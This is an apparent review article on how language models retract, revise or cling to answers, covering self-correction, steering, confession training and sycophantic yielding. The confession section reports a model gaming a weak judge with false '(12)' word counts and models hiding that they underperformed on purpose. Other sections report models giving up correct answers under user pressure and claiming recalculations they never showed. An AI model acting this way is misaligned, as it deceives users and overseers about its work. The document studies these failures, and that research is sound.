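A further experiment suggests that earlier reasoning can make a model keep a wrong answer. The researchers took traces in which one of two Qwen models had noticed a conflict between the evidence and its current, wrong answer. They let the model continue either with its earlier reasoning or with only the puzzle and a summary of the evidence and the conflict. Qwen 3.8 Max kept the wrong answer 48% of the time with its earlier reasoning and 9% of the time without it. The model usually switched to another wrong answer, so the share of correct answers rose only from 11% to 16%. Removing the reasoning also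 caused more errors when the model had started with the right answer.

*Answer Thrashing*, a set of notes on Anthropic's test report for Claude Mythos Preview, describes traces in which the model repeatedly writes one answer while its reasoning supports another. In one example, it kept writing 81.0 milliwatts when its reasoning had reached 405 or 810. Neither new evidence nor a close call between answers explains this behaviour. It occurs in an estimated 0.01% of transcripts, and the model usually recovers.

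### Diffusion language models

Most language models write from left to right and cannot change a token once they have written it. A diffusion language model works on the whole text at once. It starts with every position masked and repeats three operations:

1. It predicts a token for every masked position.
2. It keeps some of the predictions, usually those with the highest probability.
3. It masks the other positions again and makes new predictions from the fuller text.

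A diffusion model produces a complete draft at each step, so researchers can read off an answer without forcing the model to give one. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Time Is a Feature* with two versions of LLaDA, a diffusion model with eight billion parameters. In one example, the draft at step 55 of 64 contained the correct answer, 25, but the final answer was 2.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, LLaDA's final answer was correct 68.5% of the time when it wrote texts of 128 tokens. On 80.5% of the problems, at least one draft contained the correct answer. So on 12% of all problems, or 38% of those it finally got wrong, the model reached the correct answer and then changed it. Some of these early answers may have been lucky guesses, since 64 drafts give many chances to be right. The 12-point gap narrowed to about 2 points with texts of 512 tokens.

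*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) suggests one reason why refinement can fail to preserve correct text. Standard training teaches diffusion models to fill masked positions but gives no feedback on tokens that are already visible, so they get little practice at telling wrong tokens from right ones. The researchers changed a single token in working programs and asked three diffusion models to repair them. The models gave the wrong token the lowest probability in only 9 to 18% of cases.

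In these repairs, the model masked every token with a probability of 0.9 or less and predicted it again. This often replaced correct tokens and left the error in place. One model, Dream-7B, repaired 78% of the programs after one round but only 73% after four. Zhang and colleagues then trained a smaller model to restore corrupted visible tokens as well as masked ones. It repaired more programs than the same model with standard training, regardless of the number of revision rounds.

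### Voting across steps

Wang and colleagues recover some of the lost answers by letting the drafts vote. The model's answer becomes the one with the greatest total weight. A draft's weight is

f(t) = exp(5(1 − t/T)),

where T is the number of steps and t counts down from T at the first draft to 1 at the last. With 64 steps, the last draft has about 137 times the weight of the first. Voting uses drafts that the model produces anyway, so it adds almost no computation.

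For the original LLaDA model, voting raised accuracy by an average of 1.5 points across four mathematics benchmarks. On GSM8K with 128 tokens, accuracy rose from 68.5% to 70.1%, closing only a small part of the 12-point gap. This is partly because the formula gives the last nine of the 64 drafts just over half of the total weight, so the earlier drafts cannot outvote those nine if they all agree on a wrong answer. Equal weights would allow that, but they give poor early guesses too much influence. On GSM8K with 256 tokens, equal weights lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 73.4%, while the weighted vote raised it to 78.7%.

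Wang and colleagues also trained the model to change its answer less often. They grouped drafts with the same answer and rewarded low entropy across the groups. Entropy measures how evenly the drafts are spread over different answers, and it is zero if every draft agrees. The reward doesn't use the correct answer, so a model could earn it in full by giving the same wrong answer at every step. Accuracy still rose from about 21% to 46% on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. On GSM8K, where the model was already much more accurate, the gains were only 0.1 to 2 points.

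## When models withdraw their own wrong answers

A model can retract a wrong answer even if the user hasn't challenged it. This is useful because the user may not know the answer is wrong. Yang and Jia tested how often models retract wrong answers when they have the knowledge to recognise the error.

### How often models retract

They studied three small models that answer without a reasoning trace, and built a separate test set for each:

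1. They asked the model to name a person who fitted a description, either someone with a given profession and birthplace or a child of a named parent.
2. They separately asked the model about the person it had named, for example "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies contradicted it. They also kept correct answers that the replies supported, and added some from the source data.
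4. They showed the model the original question and the answer, as if it had just given that answer, and let it continue writing.

A larger model judged whether the continuation withdrew the answer, and agreed with human checkers in 77 of 80 cases.

| Wrong answers retracted (%) | Birthplace questions | Parent questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 25.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.2 | 2.9 |
| Olmo2-7B | 13.2 | 1.5 |

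Yang and Jia kept only the errors that the models recognised when asked separately, so the study doesn't measure how often models recognise their errors in general. On birthplace questions, 88 to 99% of the retracted answers were wrong. A larger model, Llama3.1-70B, retracted 53% of its wrong answers to these questions.

Some wrong answers go unretracted because the model stops too soon. Llama3.1-8B stopped right after the name in 74% of the birthplace cases. When Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the name, so that the model had to continue, the share of wrong answers it retracted rose from 26% to 57%. This made no difference on parent questions. The retraction rate also varied with the wording of the question, from 6% when it ended "Just name one" to 46% when it began "Can you name".

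### Measuring momentary belief

Each layer of a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Training chooses the weights that best separate two kinds of example. Yang and Jia trained their probes on 2,400 answers, half correct and half incorrect, to questions from other datasets. They then applied the probes to the activations immediately after each answer in their own test sets, and called the score the model's belief.

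The score predicted whether the model would retract an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The activations for an answer often resembled those for a correct one, even though the model contradicted that answer in its replies to separate questions. Three measures of uncertainty, such as how much the model's answers varied when it was asked again, predicted retractions barely better than chance, so ordinary uncertainty doesn't explain them.

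"Belief" here means a reading of the activations at one moment, while Smolin and Wilder's hidden number summarises a model's answers to many questions about the same fact. The two can conflict. For example, a model may consistently say that Clinton was born in Chicago, yet have a high belief score just after naming her as a politician born in New York.

### Changing the belief

To test whether this belief causes retraction, Yang and Jia changed it directly. They subtracted the average activations after incorrect answers from the average after correct ones, which gave a direction v. They then replaced the activations h at the last token of an answer with

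h′ = h + αv or h′ = h − αv,

where α sets the strength of the change. Adding v pushes the model towards treating the answer as correct, and subtracting it does the opposite. This method is called steering.

| Llama3.1-8B, birthplace questions | Wrong answers retracted (%) | Correct answers retracted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.8 | 2.8 |
| Steered towards "incorrect" | 92.7 | 87.0 |
| Steered towards "correct" | 0.7 | 0.0 |
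| Fine-tuned, no steering | 84.5 | 23.6 |

(The figures for correct answers follow from the precision and recall in the paper.)

With steering towards "incorrect", the model almost never ended its reply after the name. Steering also raised retractions from 57% to 97% when the added "is" already forced a continuation, so it did more than make the model keep writing. Most of this effect came through the information that later tokens draw from the answer, and little from how strongly they attend to it.

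These results are good evidence that changing the activations along v changes whether the model retracts, because v came from unrelated questions and steering with it both increased and decreased retraction in all three models. The evidence that v represents belief is weaker, since v might instead represent something closely related, such as an expectation that the next words will contradict the previous ones. The steered model retracted correct answers almost as readily as wrong ones, which fits either interpretation. Yang and Jia also didn't compare v with a random direction of the same size.

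In a further test, Yang and Jia took 188 wrong solutions to mathematics problems and steered the model near the first mistake in each. Steering towards "incorrect" led to the right final answer in 38% of cases, but steering towards "correct" also did so in 18%, so belief may account for only about 20 percentage points of the 38%.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, made the model better at telling which answers to retract. Yang and Jia trained Llama3.1-8B to follow each answer with "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer". It then rejected 84.5% of its wrong answers to birthplace questions, but also 23.6% of its correct ones. Its belief scores tracked correctness more closely, and steering along the direction found before fine-tuning still worked. The training required a verdict on every answer, and the test used the same kinds of question, so this training may not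 make models retract errors spontaneously elsewhere.

### Asking for a second look

Developers can also prompt a model to check its answer without telling it whether the answer is wrong. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

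Some earlier studies had reported gains because they used the answer key to stop the process once the model was right, so the model could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. Under the same rule, GPT-3.5 improved to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. Huang and colleagues also objected that self-correction uses extra computation, which could instead be used for more independent attempts. A debate among copies of GPT-3.5 that produced nine responses got 83.0% of the mathematics problems right, while a majority vote over nine independent responses got 88.2% right.

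### Training that rewards correction

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct its own answers. Before training, a second attempt at competition mathematics lowered its accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. Fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections didn't help much. One version still lost 14 points on the second attempt, and another, also trained on examples of correct answers left unchanged, learned never to change its answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, had a similar problem, because a model can get the full reward by answering correctly the first time and repeating that answer, without learning to correct anything.

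Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards correct second attempts while keeping the first attempts close to those of the original model. The second rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of

α(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. A positive flip earns α, a negative flip costs α, and any other outcome leaves the reward unchanged. If α is above 1, a wrong answer followed by a correction earns more in total (1 + α) than two correct answers (2), so the model could in principle profit from getting the first attempt wrong. This doesn't seem to have happened, since accuracy on first attempts rose to 60.0%.

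After training, a second attempt raised accuracy by 4.4 points, to 64.4%, whereas before training it had lowered accuracy by 11.2 points. Over 90% of that 15.6-point difference came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The original model changed 30% of its correct answers to wrong ones, while the trained model changed about 2%. The share of wrong answers fixed rose only from about 10% to 14.5%.

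Two papers from 2026 support explicitly training models to correct themselves. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* reports that models rarely learn to self-correct when rewarded only for final answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, training models to judge their own solutions made them better at finding and correcting errors.

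### When prompting now helps

Prompted self-correction works better in newer models, especially when answers are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on several kinds of task. The results for DeepSeek V3.1 varied considerably by task.

| DeepSeek V3.1 | First answer correct (%) | Second answer correct (%) | Wrong answers fixed (%) | Correct answers lost (%) |
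|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic formulas | 78.6 | 92.7 | 68 | 0.5 |
| Hard reasoning, open-ended | 35.3 | 47.0 | 22 | 7 |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 39.0 | 42.8 | 11 | 8 |
| Expert exam, multiple choice | 13.5 | 20.0 | 17 | 63 |

The logic task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. These values are hard to find but easy to check, so the model could fix many errors and almost never replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. On the expert exam, it abandoned most of its correct answers, and its accuracy rose only because so few first answers had been correct. This looks more like guessing again than detecting errors.

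Stav and colleagues didn't compare a second look with additional independent attempts, so the objection about computation still applies. They also found that Claude Haiku 4.5 revised indiscriminately in the word-association game Codenames, replacing its first clue in about 99% of turns and scoring worse as a result.

A model that detects an error may not be able to fix it. On one task in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as correct ones, yet their overall accuracy barely changed.

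### One's own errors and other people's

Models often correct an error more readily when it appears to come from someone else. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error either into the user's message or into the model's own unfinished reply, then measured how often the model reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

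If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but 28% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%, because the second rate is 65% lower than the first. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning traces was 64.5%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the model's error reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models usually had the knowledge they needed to correct it. Tsui attributes the problem to training data, in which typical replies contain no self-corrections. Fine-tuning one model on 5,306 reasoning traces, many of which included self-corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot to begin with. Every test item contained an error, though, so these results don't show how many correct answers adding "Wait" would overturn.

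The 64.5% figure also comes from errors that Tsui inserted. Models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of the errors that they had actually made and left uncorrected when those errors were presented as the user's. Moving an error from the model's reply to the user's message also changes more than its apparent author, because the model then responds in a new turn instead of continuing an unfinished text.

A model's own errors may also be harder to detect because they are the ones it finds most plausible. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) measures how well a model tells right answers from wrong ones on a scale where zero is chance. The model scored 1.78 on its own wrong answers, 2.57 on plausible wrong answers that the researchers supplied, and 5.08 on irrelevant ones.

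Models probably accept their own wrong answers partly for reasons other than plausibility. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models that checked answers about medical images accepted their own errors more often than other models' errors, even after adjustment for how readily each checker accepted answers and how convincing each model's errors were. The blind spots that caused a model's errors could still have kept it from noticing them. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), which changed only the stated author, all ten models gave higher ratings to text labelled as their own than to text labelled as another model's.

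### Reflection that repeats the failure

A model can describe its mistake well and then make it again. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to supply trick questions with tempting wrong answers, without copying any from published versions of a well-known psychological test. The models then had to explain why their rejected questions had failed and try again.

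The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44% after retries. But the models retried only the questions that had failed, so their score could not fall, and even random retries would have helped. Just asking for a replacement worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written reflection. When a retry failed, it repeated the original type of failure 85% of the time, compared with 75% expected by chance. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads, wrongly stated that it wasn't in the psychological test, and offered the same riddle again on its second attempt.

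*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found a similar gap between explanation and judgement. Of the six models that had to explain their mistakes about a writer's age, DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, often mentioning stereotypes, but its judgements also depended most on them.

### Confession training

OpenAI has trained models to report their own faults in a separate output. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain that after the model answers, it is asked for a "confession". The confession lists what a good answer should have done, whether the answer did it, and any uncertainties. A second model rewards the confession only for honesty. Admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer, so the model gains no reward by hiding it.

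The second model can be fooled, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the reward. For example, showing how one cheated on a hard programming task is much easier than solving the task. In one experiment, they asked for texts with an exact number of words in each sentence and used a weak judge to grade both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. The judge became worse at spotting such failures in the answers, while the confessions became nearly 100% accurate.

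In a later training run, confessions became more likely to admit bad behaviour when it had occurred, and changed little when it had not. Admissions became less likely, however, in one test, which checked for deliberately poor performance. There the trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to avoid a consequence of scoring well. Barak and colleagues report that confessions fail more often when the model was confused than when it broke the rules intentionally. Confession training may therefore do less for the kind of factual error that Yang and Jia studied, where the model's activations often represent the wrong answer as correct.

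A confession also leaves the original answer in place. In the word-count experiment, the model wrote in its confession that its sentences had the wrong length, but the answer still contained the false counts, so a user who saw only the answer would have no warning. To turn a confession into a retraction, the software would have to show the confession to the user or withdraw the answer.

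## Answer changes when a user disagrees

A user who objects to an answer may have spotted a mistake, but may also be guessing or wrong. Unsupported yielding means giving up a correct answer after an objection that offers no new evidence. It is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when that makes answers less accurate.

The early experiments used simple objections. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, challenged five AI assistants' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions, and the assistants sometimes gave up correct answers after stating high confidence in them. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, challenged ten models on seven classification tasks, without a matched control. On average, the models changed 46%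 of their answers and lost 17 percentage points of accuracy. They changed 27% of answers after "Are you sure?" and 57% after "I don't think so, are you sure?" Every model changed its wrong answers more often than its correct ones, but accuracy still fell because most first answers had been correct.

### How training can reward agreement

Developers usually train chatbots on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and further training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model can learn to give those answers higher scores.

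Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this changes a model. In an idealised version of the training, the probability of answer y to prompt x becomes

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(β r(x, y)),

where π₀ is the model before this training, r is the reward, and β sets how strongly the training pursues reward. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees with it 20% of the time. If every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more reward than every correction, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5β). Agreement rises to 40% at β = 2 and to 65% at β = 4. A model that never agreed before would still never agree, so this training amplifies an existing tendency and cannot create one. The average reward doesn't always settle the direction, though. At high β, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase agreement even if corrections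 earn more on average.

The size of the preference for agreement is disputed. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although truthfulness also helped. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) also checked whether the user deserved agreement. In three datasets, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but ties were the most common result. The preference was often strongest where the user was right.

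For false claims about moral or personal matters, the margin was 23.4 points among visitors to the public site Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. These results are evidence against a general human preference for flattery. But as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a model could learn to agree too broadly from cases where agreeing was right.

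### Yielding before preference training

Models show some yielding before preference training, so that training is not the only source. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families at successive stages of training. Every base model, trained mainly to continue text, moved towards an answer that someone in the prompt claimed was right, and moved further for a professor than for an unreliable source. Base models largely kept their answers after an objection that gave neither a reason nor an alternative, but all the later versions gave up answers more often than their base models did.

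In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) found a less consistent pattern across 741 saved versions from 30 lines of models. Models in most lines yielded to both opinions and bare challenges before post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Post-training increased yielding in some lines and reduced it in others. In OLMo-3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 training steps after the developers added data containing instructions, well before preference training.

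The findings on bare challenges may conflict because the studies used different kinds of first answer. Yao and colleagues challenged correct answers that the models favoured. Huang and Cai wrote the first answer for the model and tested both possible verdicts on every moral question, so one verdict usually went against the model's leaning. A base model might well give up an assigned answer more readily than one it favours.

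### Hidden and visible first answers

A user's reliability is usually unknown, which makes it hard to say how far an objection should move a model. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, a preprint of a study later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, solved this problem by stating the reliability. Their main experiment used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google:

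1. They asked the model which of two latitudes belonged to a city and calculated its confidence from the probabilities of the two options.
2. They asked again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing that answer with "xx".
3. The second prompt described another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% (chance) and 100%. This adviser agreed, disagreed, or had its answer masked as well.
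4. Gemma gave a final answer.

The researchers invented the adviser, so they could set its answer and accuracy freely. The two displays, three kinds of advice and six accuracies made 36 conditions, with 2,000 questions in each. Hiding the first answer removed any trace of it from the prompt, whereas a person would remember having answered.

Bayes' rule gives the ideal response. Suppose the model is 75% confident in B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says A. The adviser says A with probability 0.30 if B is correct and 0.70 if A is correct, so

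P(B | adviser says A) = (0.75 × 0.30) / (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 0.225 / 0.400 ≈ 0.56.

The model should lose confidence but keep its answer. If the adviser had agreed, its confidence should have risen to 0.875. With two options, a Bayesian switches only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

Gemma changed its answer far too easily when its first answer was hidden. The table gives the confidence below which it was more likely than not to change its answer.

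| Stated accuracy of a dissenting adviser | Bayesian switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

In the worked example, Gemma would usually have switched away from B. It tended to switch even when it was 75% confident and the adviser was no better than chance. Across the experiment, opposing advice lowered its confidence 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, while supporting advice raised it only 1.1 times as much.

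The Bayesian calculation assumes the two models make independent errors, but according to the prompt, they were trained on the same data. If they tend to miss the same questions, disagreement from the less accurate model is weaker evidence than the calculation assumes. Gemma's overreaction would then be larger in cases like the worked example.

### Attachment to a visible answer

Gemma changed 32.5% of its answers when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible.

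| Answers changed (%) | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser disagreed | 85.0 | 39.2 |
| Adviser's answer masked | about 12 | 0 |
| Adviser agreed | near 0 | 0 |

The 12% figure follows from the overall average. The masked cases control for random changes. When the model saw its own answer, these changes disappeared and its confidence in that answer rose by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information.

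Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations:

- Gemma might simply copy the visible answer. But in an easy task about even numbers, it changed 74.5% of first answers when the researchers displayed a wrong one in place of its own, compared with 8.8% when they displayed the real one.
- Text in the prompt might outweigh knowledge stored in the model's weights. But the attachment was about as strong for invented cities whose latitudes appeared in the prompt.
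- Gemma might favour the answer because it was its own. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model, the attachment disappeared. Gemma changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones.

The third explanation fits best, although the prompt also said the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have made its answer less persuasive. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) supports the idea of ownership. Six open models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced this overconfidence.

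Showing a model its earlier answer doesn't always stop it from changing that answer when an adviser disagrees. When the advice was masked, GPT-4o changed 35.2% of its answers if they were hidden from it and 0.7% if they were visible. When the adviser disagreed, it changed 87.9% of hidden answers and 83.8% of visible ones.

Huang and Zhang found a similar gap in newer models by replacing the model's earlier answer with prepared text. When no user objected, all the prepared answers made the models less likely to change, and adding a written rationale strengthened this effect. But when a user stated the opposite opinion, the rationale reduced yielding by only 3.1 points on average compared with a verdict alone. In several models, filler text that claimed careful thought but gave no argument had much of the same effect.

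Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone cannot explain their results, because a sycophantic model would also give too much weight to agreement. This inference is reasonable for advice from another model, but a user's opinion may have a different effect because chatbots are trained on users' approval.

### Does confidence protect an answer?

In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the more confident Gemma was, the less often it changed its answer. But a low flip rate can mean either that an objection had little influence or that the model started out very sure. Yao and colleagues separate the two by measuring the lead of the model's answer over the suggested one:

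lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer),

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it.

Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the user's suggested answer 10%, a lead of 2.1 in log-odds. Another gives them 50% and 30%, a lead of 0.5. If the suggestion shifts the log-odds by 1 toward the suggested answer in both models, only the second model's answer changes. Post-training tends to raise the probability a model assigns to its own answer, so a finished chatbot may change fewer answers than its base model even when the user's claim shifts the log-odds equally in both.

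When a user objected to an answer and named an alternative, the model's confidence had little effect on whether it kept the answer. In Yao and colleagues' study, most post-trained models gave up high-confidence answers nearly as often as low-confidence ones. The researchers interpret this as compliance with the user, not as a response to evidence. The objections may also have been strong enough to overturn nearly every answer, regardless of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found this problem with highly accurate advisers, whose disagreement changed almost every answer, so confidence could make little difference.

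The result also depends on how researchers measure confidence. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tracked several measures in the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. The model's stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when its accuracy stayed the same. Over the same turns, the probability it assigned to the text of its answer often rose. A third measure, the probability it gave to "true" when asked about its own answer, barely changed unless the user proposed a wrong answer. Claims that confident models resist pressure therefore need to specify how confidence was measured.

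### The objection and the answer it proposes

A user who says "You're wrong, it was Edward Hopper" both rejects the model's answer and supplies another. Tran tested these parts separately on short factual questions. Asking again, agreeing with the model, or saying "I think that's wrong" without an alternative corrected almost no errors, though the last did make the model abandon some correct answers. Supplying the correct answer fixed many errors, whether or not the user also said the model was wrong.

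The difference was clearest for 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong when asked a second time. Asking repeatedly fixed two of them, and asking in a new conversation fixed none. Supplying the correct answer fixed 75 to 95%, depending on the wording. The model also changed many correct answers to plausible wrong ones when those were supplied, so the corrections don't show that it recognised the right answer.

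Evidence from documents had a similar effect. On one set of trivia questions, a retrieved sentence that contained the correct answer fixed 67 to 76% of these persistent errors. Across four models, a sentence without the answer fixed at most 16% of them and turned as many as 70% of correct answers into wrong ones. Tran suggests checking that a document contains the answer before using it for a correction. A system that doesn't know the answer can only approximate this check, and an approximate check repaired few errors in a further test.

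Bare objections should have more effect on questions with only two possible answers, since rejecting one implies the other. This may partly explain why such objections changed many answers in the next experiment, which used questions about whether actions were wrong or acceptable.

### Eleven recent models under matched pressure

Huang and Zhang tested eleven models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in about 760,000 replays. Their method, SycoLens, pairs every objection with a matched control. The main test used 240 short moral accounts. In some replays, the user stated the opposite opinion at one of three levels of confidence. In others, the user disputed the answer without stating an opinion, in wording that ranged from "Are you sure?" to "I'm certain your answer is not right."

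The models that changed their answers most in response to opinions differed from those that changed them most in response to disputes. The table gives the percentage-point increase in changed answers over the control.

| Model | "I'm fairly confident this was [the opposite]" | "I don't think your answer is right" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
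| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Huang and Zhang compared the rankings of ten models using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Any two opinion lines gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.82, and so did any two disputes, at 0.88. The average correlation between an opinion line's ranking and a dispute's was −0.01. The two kinds of objection also gave different rankings with 80 new accounts and reworded objections.

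The effect of a user's confidence differed by model. Haiku 4.5 changed its answer 36 percentage points more often than in the control when the user was hesitant, but only 11 points more often when the user was certain. For Sonnet 5, the increase was 19 points with a hesitant user and 31 with a certain one. "Are you sure?" and two insults had the smallest effects, each less than 3 points on average. Laban and colleagues reported a much higher figure, 27%, for "Are you sure?" in 2023, but they used different questions, and their figure includes changes that a control would have removed.

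Two models barely responded to disagreement. Claude Opus 5 had no measurable response to the fairly confident opinion, and GPT-6 Astra changed only 2 of 24,000 answers in the main test. This firmness is useful when objections are unsupported, but could be harmful if the model also ignored good evidence. Nine of the eleven models did little or no reasoning before answering, so their results may not apply when they reason at length.

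### Yielding near the boundary

To compare boundary items with clearer ones, Huang and Zhang first collected 21 answers to each account from the model and measured how evenly they split:

u = 1 − |2p − 1|,

where p is the share of answers on one side. The value is 0 if all 21 agree and approaches 1 as they approach an even split. The researchers counted an item as near the boundary if at least four answers were in the minority. On these items, the fairly confident opinion had an effect 39.7 points larger than on unanimous ones, and the milder denial an effect 36.5 points larger.

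Some of this sensitivity could be reasonable. A model that is 55% confident should switch when a user who is right 60% of the time disagrees, but a model that is 95% confident should not. Changes on unanimous items are therefore stronger evidence that a model is yielding without good reason. Sonnet 5 still changed its answers on those items 17.5 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion.

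A model that changes its answer when a user disagrees may also be returning to its usual answer. Huang and Zhang replayed conversations in which a model had happened to give the answer it gives less often. In nine of ten models, a fairly confident opinion from the user led the model back to its usual answer 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points more often than the control did. But other user messages had nearly the same effect, so most of this change was probably not deference to the user's view.

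### Corrections and surrenders in arithmetic

The moral accounts have no agreed correct answers, so Huang and Zhang also gave six models arithmetic problems, where they could check whether an objection helped or misled the model. Each problem describes a short program that updates two numbers over many rounds, and the model has to work out whether the first number ends above or below a threshold.

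Sonnet 4.6 often checked its work after an objection. It showed calculations in 15% of replies in the control and in 70 to 91% under four of the six civil objections. Of those replies, 85 to 94% ended with the correct answer. When the user stated the opposite opinion, the model gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones, by 51 percentage points.

When a user objected, Haiku 4.5 was 16.5 percentage points more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one. Under the same objection, it changed its answer in 98% of replies that showed no calculation. In one case, it announced a careful recalculation, showed none, and replaced the correct verdict with a wrong one.

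Including a complete derivation with an answer can make a model less likely to change it when a user disagrees, even if the answer is wrong. When Sonnet 4.6's earlier message contained the full correct calculation, objections raised the rate of changed answers by only 4 to 6 points, compared with 17 to 32 when it contained just the result. A derivation with one planted error also made the model less likely to change its wrong conclusion when disputed. On new problems, a correct derivation no longer clearly reduced changes.

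### Feedback in agent systems

Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, may receive objections at several points before they finish. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) tested some components of such systems on six older models, which judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine. The models changed 4 to 11% of their judgements when told "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer", and 15.5 to 34% when a user claimed the opposite.

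The study's figures for how much contradiction reduced accuracy are inconsistent. Jittham reports that contradiction changed 19.4% of all judgements from correct to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to correct. Those changes should have lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, but the reported fall is 6.3. Accuracy fell either way, so the results suggest that false objections do more harm than good on this task. They are weaker evidence about working agents, because the models had no tools, plans or lasting memory, and most conversations had only one follow-up.

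Memory may be a different source of pressure to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user profile directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models. An earlier conversation with a different persona also increased it, so the effect doesn't require accurate information about the current user.

### Interpreting a flip rate

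A flip rate with a matched control can measure how much one objection changes a model's answers to a particular set of questions, but not whether the changes are improvements. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 two-option questions correctly, and each changes 20 answers after an objection. The first changes 5 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, so it ends with 80 correct. The second changes 18 correct answers and 2 wrong ones, so it ends with 54 correct.

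The choice of questions can greatly change the rate. Sonnet 5's average effect on the moral accounts was 25.5 points, because most of its answers were unanimous, but it was about 92 points on ten items near its boundary. A test split evenly between items near the boundary and unanimous ones would give the same model a score of about 55.

The answer format also matters. When Huang and Zhang asked for "yes" or "no" instead of a free reply with a verdict, the correlation between rankings under opinions and under disputes rose from about zero to 0.65. Objections made models more inclined to say "no", regardless of which verdict "no" stood for. When the question was phrased so that this tendency could not inflate the correlation, it was only 0.34.

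Two models that yield to users equally on average may do so on different questions. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions would make the released version of Tülu-3 8B yield most, after accounting for those on which its answers changed without pressure. Results from the model's own preference-training stage removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while results from a sibling trained differently from the same base model removed only 19%. A developer who tests one model therefore learns little about which questions will make its sibling yield.

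## Separating justified updates from giving in

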